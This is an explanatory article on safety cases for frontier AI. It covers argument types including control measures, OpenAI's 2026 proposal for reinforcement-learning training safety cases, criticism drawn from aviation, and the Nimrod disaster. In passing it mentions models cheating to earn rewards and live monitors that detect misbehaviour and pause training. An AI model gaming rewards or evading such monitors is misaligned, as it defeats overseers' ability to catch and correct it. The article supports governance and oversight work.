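| Visitors stay out of the corridor | Locks, and a month of door records | Someone holding a door open |

The case also needs an argument that these claims together are enough. For example, a reviewer might notice that none of them covers a patient who trips over the robot after it has stopped.

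*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that companies use safety cases to explain why their most advanced AI systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument a company could make: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it can be trusted although it is able to do harm, or that credible AI advisers consider it safe. As systems become more capable, the first argument becomes harder to make and the company has to rely more on the others.

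On 29 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that companies prepare a safety case before they train frontier models by reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the case would cover whether the training avoids rewarding models for cheating, whether the environment contains them, and whether a live monitor can detect misbehaviour and pause the run if necessary. Companies would also keep tamper-proof records of what the agents did.

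IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would review each case, and any one could veto the training. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, training would pause automatically. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage.

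The proposal covers training by reinforcement learning but not deployment, and the reviewers work for the company that wants to train the model. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because models can gain unexpected abilities as they improve. Feakins and colleagues criticise the safety cases proposed for frontier AI from the standpoint of those industries, where engineers have decades of experience judging whether such arguments are convincing.

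Experience with a system does not always help people judge its safety. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its makers had completed a safety case for it the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft. Because the Nimrod had flown for decades, the people who prepared the case had assumed it was safe and treated the case as paperwork to confirm this. A company that has spent heavily on a model has a similar reason to look for evidence that the model is safe.

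Reviewers can counter this by looking for reasons the case might be wrong, but they need access to the evidence. OpenAI later proposed that companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass each agreed level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI would base these levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The perplexity figures OpenAI published come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.
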